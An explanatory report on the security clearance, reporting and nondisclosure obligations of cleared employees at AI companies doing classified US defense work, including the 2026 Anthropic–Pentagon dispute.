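# Obligations and Protections of Cleared Contractor Employees at AI Companies

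## Security clearances and how AI companies came to need them

A security clearance is the US government's finding that a person or a company may have access to classified information. Aircraft makers, shipyards and their engineers have held clearances for decades. Large AI models first reached classified government systems only in 2024. By the end of 2026, several of their developers had signed agreements for classified work, and at least two were recruiting staff to manage clearances.

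A cleared employee of an AI company remains a private-sector worker, but owes the government duties that an uncleared colleague does not. They must report events in their own life and certain conduct by fellow employees, and must keep secrets long after leaving the job. Cleared civil servants have much the same duties, but different protections when they raise a concern. A company employee is protected mainly by whistleblower statutes written for contractors' staff.

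### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

Classification levels depend on the estimated harm from unauthorized release. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the regulation that governs how contractors protect classified information, defines Confidential information as material whose unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. For Secret information, the expected damage is "serious". The executive order that sets out these levels reserves Top Secret, the highest of the three, for "exceptionally grave damage".

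Only officials with written authority can make the initial decision to classify information, but a contractor's employee who restates or summarizes classified material must carry its classification over to the new document. An evaluation report that describes Secret test data is therefore also Secret, even if an AI company's engineer wrote it about the company's own model.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give a person access to SCI. They also need separate approval and must sign a separate nondisclosure agreement. Special access programs place similar restrictions on other particularly sensitive projects.

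Under the NISPOM rule, a person may receive classified information only with a favorable eligibility finding, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, so a clearance alone is not enough. A person has a need-to-know when whoever holds the information judges that the person requires it for a classified contract or program. Two cleared engineers at the same company may therefore be unable to discuss a fault that one of them found if the other works on a different project.

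### The company's clearance and the employee's

The government clears companies and people separately, and a company whose staff will handle classified information needs both kinds of clearance. A personal clearance covers one individual, while a facility clearance, which the NISPOM rule calls an entity eligibility determination, covers an organization. Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to a legal entity more than to a building. It covers information up to a stated classification level, and the government can limit it to particular contracts. It does not by itself allow the company to store classified material, and SCI requires a further assessment. Under the rule, the government also assesses the particular entity that will receive the information, so a parent company's clearance does not automatically cover a subsidiary.

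A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. It needs a sponsor, either a government contracting activity (an agency office with authority to buy) or an already cleared contractor that wants to bring the company into classified work. The sponsor must show that the work requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most cleared contractors for the Department of Defense, then examines the company's ownership, foreign ties and senior managers. The Department of Energy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have their own authority in their fields.

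An employee called the facility security officer runs the company's security program and receives reports from cleared staff. This officer and the company's senior management official must hold clearances. The company puts forward other employees whose tasks require access. Government investigators look into their backgrounds, and government adjudicators, not the employer, decide whether to grant clearances. The contracting activity tells the company which parts of the work are classified and at what level. Only US citizens can receive ordinary clearances, though a non-citizen can sometimes receive a limited authorization up to Secret.

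The need for a clearance depends on whether people have access, which the rule defines as the "ability and opportunity" to learn classified information. An engineer who could read classified prompts on a screen in the room has access even if she doesn't read them. A developer whose software runs on a classified network may have no access, because it can give a finished model to a cleared partner whose own staff install it, connect it to classified data and watch the results, without anyone at the developer seeing a query. A model's presence on a classified network therefore doesn't prove that its developer held a clearance. Nor does a signed agreement prove that the developer held one on a given date, because a company can sign first and go through the clearance process afterwards.

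### From partners' systems to direct agreements

The first dated case is a test that began in April 2024. Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, probed Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that nobody had previously used a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a top secret environment.

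Operational use came through partners. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies on a Palantir system accredited for Secret data. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in the dispute described below, attributes Claude's entry into classified systems to such partnerships. Anthropic also built models for this purpose, and its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) announced a version that agencies had already deployed in classified environments. An unnamed source quoted in Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) said its use extended to the top secret level.

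Direct agreements with the Department of Defense followed that summer, beginning with OpenAI's in June. On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* reports that the awards were other transaction agreements, a legal form outside ordinary procurement.

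The announcement does not mention clearances. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, which a news outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They provide for the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats, and to brief the department, sometimes in classified settings. Anyone who attended a classified session would have needed a clearance, but the briefing clause does not show that a session took place or who went.

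In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to all but two uses, lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four days to accept the full demand. Amodei refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed his department that day to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic believes no American company had received before.

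OpenAI signed its own classified deployment agreement the same day. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes it as permitting use of OpenAI's services across the military's classified networks. The amended text also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, which can include combatant commands. OpenAI said publicly that cleared staff would take part. Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements for classified networks.

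On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, the startup Reflection, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and, some hours after the others, Oracle. The agreements cover the department's Impact Levels 6 and 7, meaning networks for Secret data and for the most highly classified data. A department spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that some of the eight were on contract and others were still settling details. DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had full authorization to deploy (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

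By September the Defense Department had nearly finished replacing Claude. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, were by then working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

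Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still open on November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

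### Which companies hold a facility clearance of their own

DCSA does not publish its register of cleared companies, and the NISPOM rule forbids contractors from using their facility clearances for advertising. Much of the evidence on clearances at AI companies therefore comes from job postings, chiefly Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist* and OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* and *Personnel Security Specialist*.

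| Company | Agreement with the Department of Defense | Model on classified networks | Own facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documented, July 2025 | Documented from 2024, through partners; almost fully replaced by September 2026 | Documented in a job posting, date of grant unknown |
| OpenAI | Documented, 2025; classified deployment from February 27, 2026 | Documented by September 2026 (Vincent) | Inferred from job postings |
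| Google | Documented, July 2025; classified follow-up in 2026 | Agreed; actual use inferred | Inferred from earlier cloud work |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Documented, July 2025; classified follow-up in 2026 | Documented by September 2026 (Vincent) | Inferred for SpaceX, open for xAI |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Announced May 1, 2026 | Agreed; status of each unclear | Inferred from earlier cloud work |
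| NVIDIA, Reflection | Announced May 1, 2026 | Agreed; status of each unclear | Open |

The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, whose own job posting describes a team that "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances". The available job-board copy is undated, but it uses the abbreviation DoW, for Department of War, a name the administration adopted only in September 2025. It doesn't give the clearances' level or the date they were granted, so the 2024 deployments may have relied entirely on Palantir's and Amazon's clearances. According to the March 2026 complaint, the government had also given Anthropic's *personnel* the clearances they needed for classified work, and these were still in place after the designation.

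It is less clear whether the company's own clearance will outlast the dispute. A facility clearance depends on a continuing need for access, and a department that moves its work elsewhere no longer provides that need. Other sponsors may remain. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency, itself part of the Department of Defense, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, while the ban was in force.

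OpenAI's job postings describe staff who run security for its SCI and special access programs, oversee the accreditation of secure rooms, and keep records in the system DCSA uses for facility clearances. They never state that the company holds a facility clearance. A company without one would have little use for most of this work, though it might hire ahead of an expected approval. The undated postings are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI held a clearance when they were published, but much weaker evidence that it held one on February 27, 2026.

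Since December 2022, four of the older firms, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, have shared a Department of Defense cloud contract that extends to Top Secret data. SpaceX, another older firm, launches spy satellites. Given this work, some entity in each corporate group almost certainly holds a facility clearance. The work does not show which entity holds it, or whether the people who build the AI models work for that entity.

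### Which employees are affected

Cleared employees include security staff, managers of classified programs, engineers who install or maintain models on government systems, researchers who test models against classified material, and a few senior executives. Neither company's job postings give a headcount. Anthropic was looking for only the second member of its industrial security team since the program began, which suggests a small cleared population, while OpenAI wanted someone able to handle a "high-volume operational queue". Most employees at these companies remain uncleared because they train models or build commercial products, and no contract requires them to see classified information. Under the NISPOM rule, contractors must also keep clearance requests to the minimum the work needs.

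This division matters for AI safety because people may learn of a model's faults through classified work they cannot discuss. Anthropic could argue in open court that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons because that judgment rested on the company's general knowledge of its model. But an engineer posted to a combatant command who watched a model misread a target could not share the classified details with the company's uncleared safety researchers, a journalist or a conference audience. Senior people can also lack information about how a model was used. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know.

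## What the industrial security rule requires of cleared employees

The NISPOM rule places most of its duties on the company, which must train its cleared employees, collect their reports and pass many of those reports to the government. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote the rule to cover agreements, licenses and grants as well as ordinary contracts, so it also covers classified work under the other transaction agreements of 2025. Its definition of cleared employees includes people whose eligibility the government is still assessing, so an engineer may have to file reports months before she sees a classified document.

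### Training and the officials in charge

*Procedures*, section 117.7 of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes three company officials jointly responsible for the program. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the company's classified operations and cannot delegate accountability for them. This official appoints the facility security officer and the insider threat program senior official, who may be the same employee. All three must hold clearances at the same level as the company's.

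Section 117.12 requires an initial briefing before an employee gets access to classified information, refresher briefings afterwards, and a debriefing when access ends. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear companies, has a parallel rule that requires the first briefing to cover threat awareness, defensive security, the classification system, the employee's reporting duties, and the security procedures for the particular job. The Defense Department's list is much the same.

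Cleared employees also take insider-threat training before they gain access, and again every year. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access will use it to harm national security, knowingly or not, so the term covers carelessness as well as spying.

### What employees report about themselves

SEAD 3, a government-wide directive in force since 2017, lists the events in their lives that cleared people must report. The Defense Department applied it to contractors' staff through a final rule in the Federal Register (2020). People with Top Secret eligibility have a longer list. According to DCSA's guidance page for contractors, *The NISPOM Rule*, they must follow it even if they currently handle only Secret material. The table condenses the lists in Exum and McEllen's training slides, *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*.

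| Subject | Every cleared employee | Added at Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ties | Unofficial travel abroad; close continuing relationships with foreign nationals; contact with foreign intelligence; applying for foreign citizenship; having or using a foreign passport | Foreign business, bank accounts or property; voting in a foreign election |
| Household | No general duty | Marriage; cohabitation; a foreign roommate for more than 30 days; adopting a child who is not a US citizen |
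| Money | Bankruptcy; debts more than 120 days overdue; cryptocurrency known to have foreign state backing or to sit on a foreign exchange | Unusual gains of $10,000 or more; garnished wages |
| Conduct and health | Arrests; alcohol or drug treatment; certain psychiatric diagnoses and hospital stays | Nothing further |
| Approaches | Attempts to obtain classified information, including by journalists | Nothing further |

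Cleared employees must report all foreign travel except trips in direct support of a US government contract. A cleared researcher who flies to Vienna to present a commercial paper is on "unofficial" travel, even though her employer sent her. Before she leaves, she must give the facility security officer a full itinerary, including any planned meetings with foreign citizens, and she must report changes within five business days of her return. The Defense Department treats the trip as approved once she and the company complete the required steps, so no official has to rule on it individually. For some countries, the company must also arrange a counterintelligence briefing.

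DCSA explains that the $10,000 reporting threshold applies to windfalls, such as an inheritance or winnings, and not to performance bonuses or properly documented sales of personal assets at a reasonable price. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. On DCSA's reasoning, an employee who sells vested shares to an investor would have nothing to report, although its explanation does not address shares.

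Employees must report a journalist who seeks classified information from them, even if they reveal nothing. This duty does not cover an interview request about the company's published safety policy. DCSA defines the media broadly enough to include a blogger or podcast host who covers national security.

The health category depends partly on the employee's judgment. Counseling for grief or stress is not on the list, but Exum and McEllen include any condition the employee feels substantially harms their judgment, reliability or trustworthiness.

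### What employees report about each other

Cleared employees must also report certain conduct by other cleared people. The slides list eight kinds:

- unwillingness to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements
- unexplained wealth or excessive debt
- alcohol abuse
- illegal drug use
- apparent mental health problems that may affect the protection of secrets
- criminal conduct
- misuse of government property or information systems
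- any other activity that raises doubts about the person's eligibility

The final item is open-ended, but DCSA's guidance limits such reports to behavior that may affect the protection of classified or other legally protected information. A colleague's opposition to a defense contract would not meet that test on its own.

The company can combine these reports with its own records. Section 117.7 requires an insider-threat program that will "gather, integrate, and report" information about potential threats. When federal officials investigate an employee, the company must give them relevant personnel and supervisory files on request, and security, cybersecurity and human-resources records. It must also arrange private interviews with staff during working hours. Investigators could obtain a manager's note about an argument over military use if they considered it relevant.

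### What the company reports to the government

Section 117.8 of the rule (*Reporting requirements*, Code of Federal Regulations) obliges a company to report adverse information about any cleared employee. Information is adverse if it reflects badly on the person's integrity or character, suggests that they may not be able to protect secrets, makes their access clearly contrary to national security, or marks them as an insider threat. For most AI companies' defense work, the report goes to DCSA. The company must report even after the employee leaves, and if the employee works at a government site, the security contact there also receives a copy. A company may not base a report on rumor or innuendo, but the section sets no further standard of proof.

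Companies must report several other events, none of which need involve wrongdoing by the employee:

- **Suspicious contacts.** Someone of any nationality tries to draw information out of a cleared employee or obtain classified information illegally.
- **Changes in status.** A cleared employee dies, leaves the company, or changes name or citizenship.
- **Refusal to sign.** An employee declines to sign the SF-312, the nondisclosure agreement that everyone must sign before access.
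- **Withdrawal.** An employee no longer wants a clearance or continued access. Under paragraph (c)(5), the company must report both the wish and "the reason for that request".

If the company learns of confirmed or possible spying, terrorism, sabotage or subversion at one of its sites, it must also promptly write to the nearest FBI field office and send DCSA a copy. This duty applies whether or not the suspect is a cleared employee.

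### Discipline and defamation

If an engineer commits a security violation, such as pasting a sentence from a Secret report into an ordinary company chat, the company must immediately begin a preliminary inquiry. If the inquiry confirms a loss or compromise of classified information, the company must promptly send DCSA an initial report. It must then send a final report that includes the engineer's name and Social Security number, any earlier incidents, and the disciplinary action.

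The rule calls the findings about the engineer's fault an individual culpability report. The company must say whether the violation involved deliberate disregard of security requirements, negligence, or a recent or recurring pattern of carelessness or poor judgment. It must also track violations over time so that it can recognize such patterns.

Each company must establish and apply a graduated scale of discipline, but the rule does not specify the steps, so one company might give a written warning for a first careless mistake and another might suspend the employee. DCSA can offer examples without imposing a common scale. An employee therefore has to consult the company's policy to learn the likely penalty for an error.

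An employee who considers a report false will find it hard to sue the company for defamation. Section 117.8 relies on *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 Fourth Circuit decision, and later cases, under which a contractor is not liable for defamation over communications that the rule or its contract requires it to make to a federal agency. This protection does not cover what a manager tells a journalist or another employer, and it might not cover a report based on rumor, which the rule forbids. The whistleblower statutes govern whether a company has punished someone for a protected disclosure.

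### A researcher who withdraws

An AI company puts forward a hypothetical safety researcher, a US citizen, for Top Secret eligibility. Her partner is a French citizen with a green card, and she writes papers with colleagues at universities in Canada and Germany. After a year of classified work, she decides she cannot continue in good conscience.

| Event | Report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
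| The company puts her forward | Her background questionnaire, including her foreign ties | Government investigators |
| Her partner moves in | Cohabitation, and a significant change in a foreign relationship | Facility security officer, then DCSA |
| She works on a paper with her co-authors | None, if the contact stays professional | Nobody |
| One co-author becomes a close friend | A continuing relationship with a foreign national | Facility security officer, then DCSA |
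| She presents the paper abroad | Her itinerary, including planned meetings with the co-authors | Facility security officer, then DCSA |
| A co-author presses her about the classified project | A suspicious contact | Facility security officer, then DCSA; also the FBI if it suggests possible espionage |
| She asks to stop classified work | Her wish to withdraw and her reason | DCSA, from the company |
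| She later resigns | The end of her employment | DCSA, from the company |

Her partner's green card makes no difference, because DCSA counts a permanent resident as a foreign national. Discussing a paper with her co-authors does not create a reportable relationship, but a friendship with one of them can. Under DCSA's guidance, she must report the contact if she knows the person's name and nationality, has shared private information that she would not willingly make public, and expects the contact to continue. Even a purely professional co-author can appear in government records through her travel report.

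The rule does not specify how much detail a company must report about an employee's withdrawal from classified work. If she tells her manager that she will not help a model select targets, the company has a specific objection to report, but if she mentions only personal reasons, it has little else to report. The company must also debrief her, and her promise to keep secrets still applies after her access ends.

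Withdrawing for reasons of conscience does not by itself meet the definition of adverse information, so the company should not have to file a second report. It would have to file one if it had grounds to think that she might disclose secrets. Section 117.8 does not require the company to find her work that does not need a clearance, so her job may depend on whether it has another position for her.

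### Citizenship and foreign ownership

AI companies recruit researchers from many countries, and the rule does not stop a cleared company from employing them. Subject to other laws, non-citizens can do any work that does not require access to classified information. Cleared employees do not have to report foreign colleagues merely because they share an office or a project. DCSA exempts ordinary contact with foreign coworkers and customers from reporting unless the relationship involves affection, intimacy or personal obligation, or extends beyond work and includes an exchange of private information. A coworker with both US and foreign citizenship does not count as a foreign national for this purpose.

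Citizenship has more effect on who can run the company's classified business. Security officials must be US citizens unless circumstances are exceptional. Other people with influence over the company, such as a founder or major shareholder, may need clearances too. The government can instead let the board formally exclude them from classified information. The board must then affirm that the person's position does not enable them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A foreign co-founder could therefore remain in office without being able to learn what the company's model did on a classified network.

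The government also examines foreign ownership, control or influence over the company. A cleared company must report material changes and notify DCSA in writing when talks with a foreign investor could reasonably lead to effective foreign control. The government may accept safeguards such as a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. These reports concern the company rather than individual employees, but if the company lost its facility clearance, all its employees would have to stop classified work.

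Companies with no classified work may soon have to make similar disclosures. National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) describes a Defense Department proposal from May 2026 that would require contractors to disclose ownership information if they hold defense contracts above $5 million. The proposal would generally exempt commercial products and services, but the department could require disclosure for some commercial contracts involving sensitive data or systems. The effect on AI developers would depend on how the department categorized their models.

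### The security case and the risk to dissenters

The government wants these reports because foreign intelligence services try to recruit people with access and can use their debts or relatives abroad to pressure them. An early report lets a security officer intervene before an approach becomes blackmail. AI companies also hold valuable information themselves, and a recent criminal case concerns an alleged attempt to record such information at OpenAI.

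On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. According to the complaint, cameras recorded him near the room on several dates although he was not authorized to attend meetings there, which often covered unpublished technical work and the company's dealings with government. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors also have footage from October 5 that shows him planting a device.

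A federal magistrate judge initially held the engineer as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He was later released on a $1 million bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). On November 25 prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on December 3.

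The allegations remain unproven, and the charge is unlawful interception of conversations, not espionage or mishandling classified information. As a Saudi national, the engineer was almost certainly not a cleared employee, so SEAD 3 would not have required him to report his Saudi contacts. The researchers in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) concluded more broadly that AI companies need tighter controls on staff access to sensitive information. The case supports that conclusion more strongly than it supports asking cleared employees about their marriages and bank accounts.

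*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the indictment of three engineers over alleged thefts from Google and other companies, with confidential data going to places that included Iran. Like the previous case, this one is limited as evidence because the charges concern trade secrets, not the misuse of a clearance.

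Reports meant to catch spies can also identify an employee who objects to the work. A colleague might describe her objections as unwillingness to follow rules, and the insider-threat program could combine that description with a manager's notes. She might never learn who spoke about her, because the government can withhold the identity of a source to whom it expressly promised confidentiality. The withdrawal report carries a more direct risk because the company must report her reason for withdrawing even if everyone trusts her, whereas an adverse information report requires someone to see a problem with her character or reliability.

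The rule offers dissenters some protection. Besides the ban on rumor, section 117.7 provides for federal hotlines on which contractor employees can report security irregularities "without fear of reprisal". Companies must tell all personnel about the hotlines, though the rule encourages people to use company channels. The section creates no remedy for an employee who suffers reprisal. It is unclear whether a complaint that a model is unreliable would count as a security irregularity, but companies must also tell staff that they can use the hotlines for issues "of national security significance".

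The regulation's text does not show how often companies report dissenters. Companies under DCSA's oversight must write their own procedures for SEAD 3 reports, and DCSA reviews those procedures. Two companies could both comply even if one records a single neutral phrase about an employee's withdrawal and the other sends a full account of the employee's political views. Evidence of misuse would have to come from the reports, the employees concerned, or their complaints and lawsuits.

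### Whether the 2023 amendments took effect

On December 13, 2023, the Defense Department proposed changes to the rule. The law firm Wiley Rein summarized them in *DoD Proposes Amendments to National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2023). The department proposed to limit routine security reviews to one every 12 months, conduct unannounced reviews only when classified information might be in imminent danger, and clarify which security officials could qualify for an exception to the citizenship requirement. The main change to employees' personal reports would let companies submit many foreign trips together. The department also admitted that it had underestimated what SEAD 3 would cost contractors.

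As of July 9, 2026, the rule did not include the proposed limits on reviews. It still let the government decide how often to review a company and conduct unannounced reviews at its discretion. In May 2025, the industrial security program's advisory committee recorded a Defense Department update on the rule's status (NISPPAC, 2025). ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, has an undated entry headed "Rule Amendment Published" in *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)*, but the heading could refer to the 2023 proposal. Companies can already combine travel reports without the amendment, using a DCSA tool that lets them submit many employees' trips together at intervals of up to 30 days.

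## What cleared employees promise not to disclose

A researcher who withdraws from classified work still has a duty of secrecy after she loses her access. Up to four documents can limit what she may say. She will have signed the SF-312 with the government, and a separate agreement if she handled SCI. Her employer's contract for the project may restrict disclosure of unclassified information about it, and her employment papers protect the company's business secrets. Permission under one document does not release her from the others.

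### The SF-312

Employees who sign an SF-312 promise never to disclose classified information unless they have verified that the government authorized the recipient to have it, or the responsible agency has given them written permission. The promise covers conversations, marked and unmarked documents, and material that an agency is still deciding whether to classify. If employees do not know whether something is classified, they must ask an authorized official before disclosing it.

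A cleared employee's promise not to disclose classified information lasts for life unless the government releases her in writing, but a particular document usually stops being secret sooner. *Classified National Security Information*, the White House's 2009 executive order that defines the three classification levels, requires the official who classifies information to set a date or event for its declassification, in most cases within 25 years. When the date arrives, *Classification*, section 117.13 of the NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires contractors to seek guidance from the contracting activity. Declassification is not itself approval for public release, so an employee still cannot simply publish the information.

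A leak does not end the duty either. If a newspaper prints a secret report about the company's model, cleared staff must keep protecting the report's contents. An engineer who knows the story is accurate cannot confirm it to an uncleared colleague. If an employee downloads the report, the company must notify its oversight agency.

A signer who breaches the agreement can lose her clearance and any position that depends on it. By signing, she also assigns to the government anything she might earn from an unauthorized disclosure of classified information, and the government can ask a court to block publication. Leaking classified information can be a federal crime, chiefly under the Espionage Act. An employee may refuse to sign, but then she gets no access and the company must report her refusal.

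### The SCI agreement and *Snepp*

The separate agreement for SCI dates back to at least the 1980s. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, a 1983 presidential directive required government and contractor employees to sign a nondisclosure agreement before access, and the Director of Central Intelligence required another for SCI. The modern SCI agreement, Form 4414, also requires prepublication review, which the SF-312 does not.

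The signer must submit any writing for review, including fiction, if it contains SCI or is presented as containing it, if it describes activities that produce or relate to SCI, or if she has reason to believe it draws on SCI. The agency that last authorized her access reviews the draft and has 30 working days to respond. She cannot show the draft to anyone who lacks SCI access until the agency approves it in writing.

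AI research papers often have several authors, so it matters when an author submits material for review. A Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires her to submit covered material before she discusses it with a co-author or publisher, even if a spouse, friend or ghost writer prepares the text with her help. The rule applies only to people bound by the Justice Department's agreements, and other agencies have their own procedures, but Form 4414 also requires review before the material is shared with co-authors.

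Form 4414 does not cover a paper about a commercial model if the paper does not draw on SCI. But a researcher who has spent a year testing models on intelligence reports may not be able to tell whether her idea for a new test came from them, so the safe course is to ask the agency.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court established what the government can recover from an author who skips review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to get the agency's approval before publishing anything about it, but he published a book on its work in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

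The Court ruled against Snepp by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument. It imposed a constructive trust, an order that treated the book's profits as property Snepp held for the government. The majority reasoned that Snepp had broken a duty of trust by deciding for himself what was safe to print, and that the agency would struggle to prove ordinary damages without revealing secrets. The dissenters objected that no statute authorized this remedy and that the book had disclosed nothing the government was entitled to keep secret.

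Snepp had worked for the government, but company employees should not expect more lenient treatment. Signers of Form 4414 acknowledge that they hold a position of special trust and assign to the government any earnings from a publication that violates the form's terms. In 2019 a federal judge in Virginia ruled for the government against Edward Snowden, who had published a memoir without review. He had signed secrecy agreements first as a CIA employee and later while working for contractors of the National Security Agency. But an employee who has signed only the SF-312 assigns earnings from disclosures of classified information, so she does not forfeit the income from an unclassified book merely because nobody reviewed it.

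### Restrictions on unclassified information

Much of the information on a defense project is unclassified, including meeting schedules, test plans and complaints about software. A standard defense procurement clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, can restrict this information too. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* introduced a version, in use from February 2026, that bars the company from releasing any unclassified information about the contract or a related program to outsiders. The exceptions are information the contracting officer has approved for release in writing, information that was already public, and projects the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

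Even in procurement contracts, contracting officers insert the clause only when a company will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive for the public. A company that wants approval to release information must apply at least ten business days before the planned release and identify the exact information. A subcontractor applies through the prime contractor, so an AI developer that supplied its model under a Palantir contract containing this clause would send its request through Palantir.

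The clause binds the company, which passes the restriction to its staff through its own policies. It restricts release outside "the Contractor's organization," so it would not stop an engineer from describing an unclassified fault to an uncleared safety researcher at the same company.

Other transaction agreements, the legal form of the 2025 AI awards, do not include procurement clauses by default, but the parties can add them. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* contains an adapted version of the disclosure restriction in which an "Agreement Officer" gives the approval. A defense agreement can therefore include the restriction, but this is not evidence that any AI company accepted one.

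An AI company doing classified work could face a similar restriction even without the DFARS clause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security classification requirements and guidance* requires agencies to attach a security classification specification to agreements as well as contracts that involve classified access. The Defense Department usually uses DD Form 254 for this, and the form bars public release of information about the contract, classified or not, without government approval.

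The company's own confidentiality agreement usually covers unpublished research, model details and customer information, whether or not the government is interested in them. The company can waive this agreement but cannot waive the SF-312. An agency that clears a paper for publication has decided only that the government does not object, so the employee may still need the company's permission to publish.

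### What the government can classify

Under the 2009 order, an official can classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have classification authority. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the government. It must fall into a listed category, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Several categories could fit AI work: military operations, intelligence methods, technological matters related to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. For a commercial developer, the second condition matters most, because a fact about its product can be alarming even if the government did not produce or commission it and does not own or control it.

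The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. For example, an official would break the order by marking a report Secret because it shows that the agency relied on faked test scores when it bought a model. An employee who reads the report still cannot decide on her own to treat it as unclassified, but she can challenge the classification.

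Under the order, people with authorized access who believe in good faith that a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Under section 117.13, a contractor's challenge goes through the company, which first asks the contracting activity to correct the problem and then files a formal written challenge. If the company gets no written answer within 60 days, it asks its oversight agency for help. If it gets no response within 120 days, it may appeal to an interagency panel. Everyone must protect the information while the challenge is pending.

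An individual employee needs the company's cooperation to use this route, because the company files the challenge. The section's ban on adverse action applies to government action against the contractor, but doesn't stop the contractor from acting against the employee. The order's own challenge procedure excludes documents submitted for prepublication review.

Few classification decisions are original. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which counts are available. Company staff make derivative decisions when they carry a classification over to a new document, and their practical problem is deciding whether existing guidance covers that document.

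### Models, weights and test results

Under Section 117.13, information that a company originates outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information to which the company already had access. The government must also own or control at least part of the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. A general-purpose model trained on public and licensed data meets neither condition, and neither do its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Selling the military a license to run the model should not change this, since a software license ordinarily leaves ownership with the developer.

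NASA's rules are similar. A 2008 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations barred NASA from classifying private research that revealed no prior classified information unless the government acquired a "proprietary interest" in the product. Under the Code's *Proprietary information*, as of 2025, if NASA declines to support a proposal but thinks its contents would merit classification if they were under government jurisdiction, it normally advises the contractor why safeguarding would be appropriate, because it has no power to classify them.

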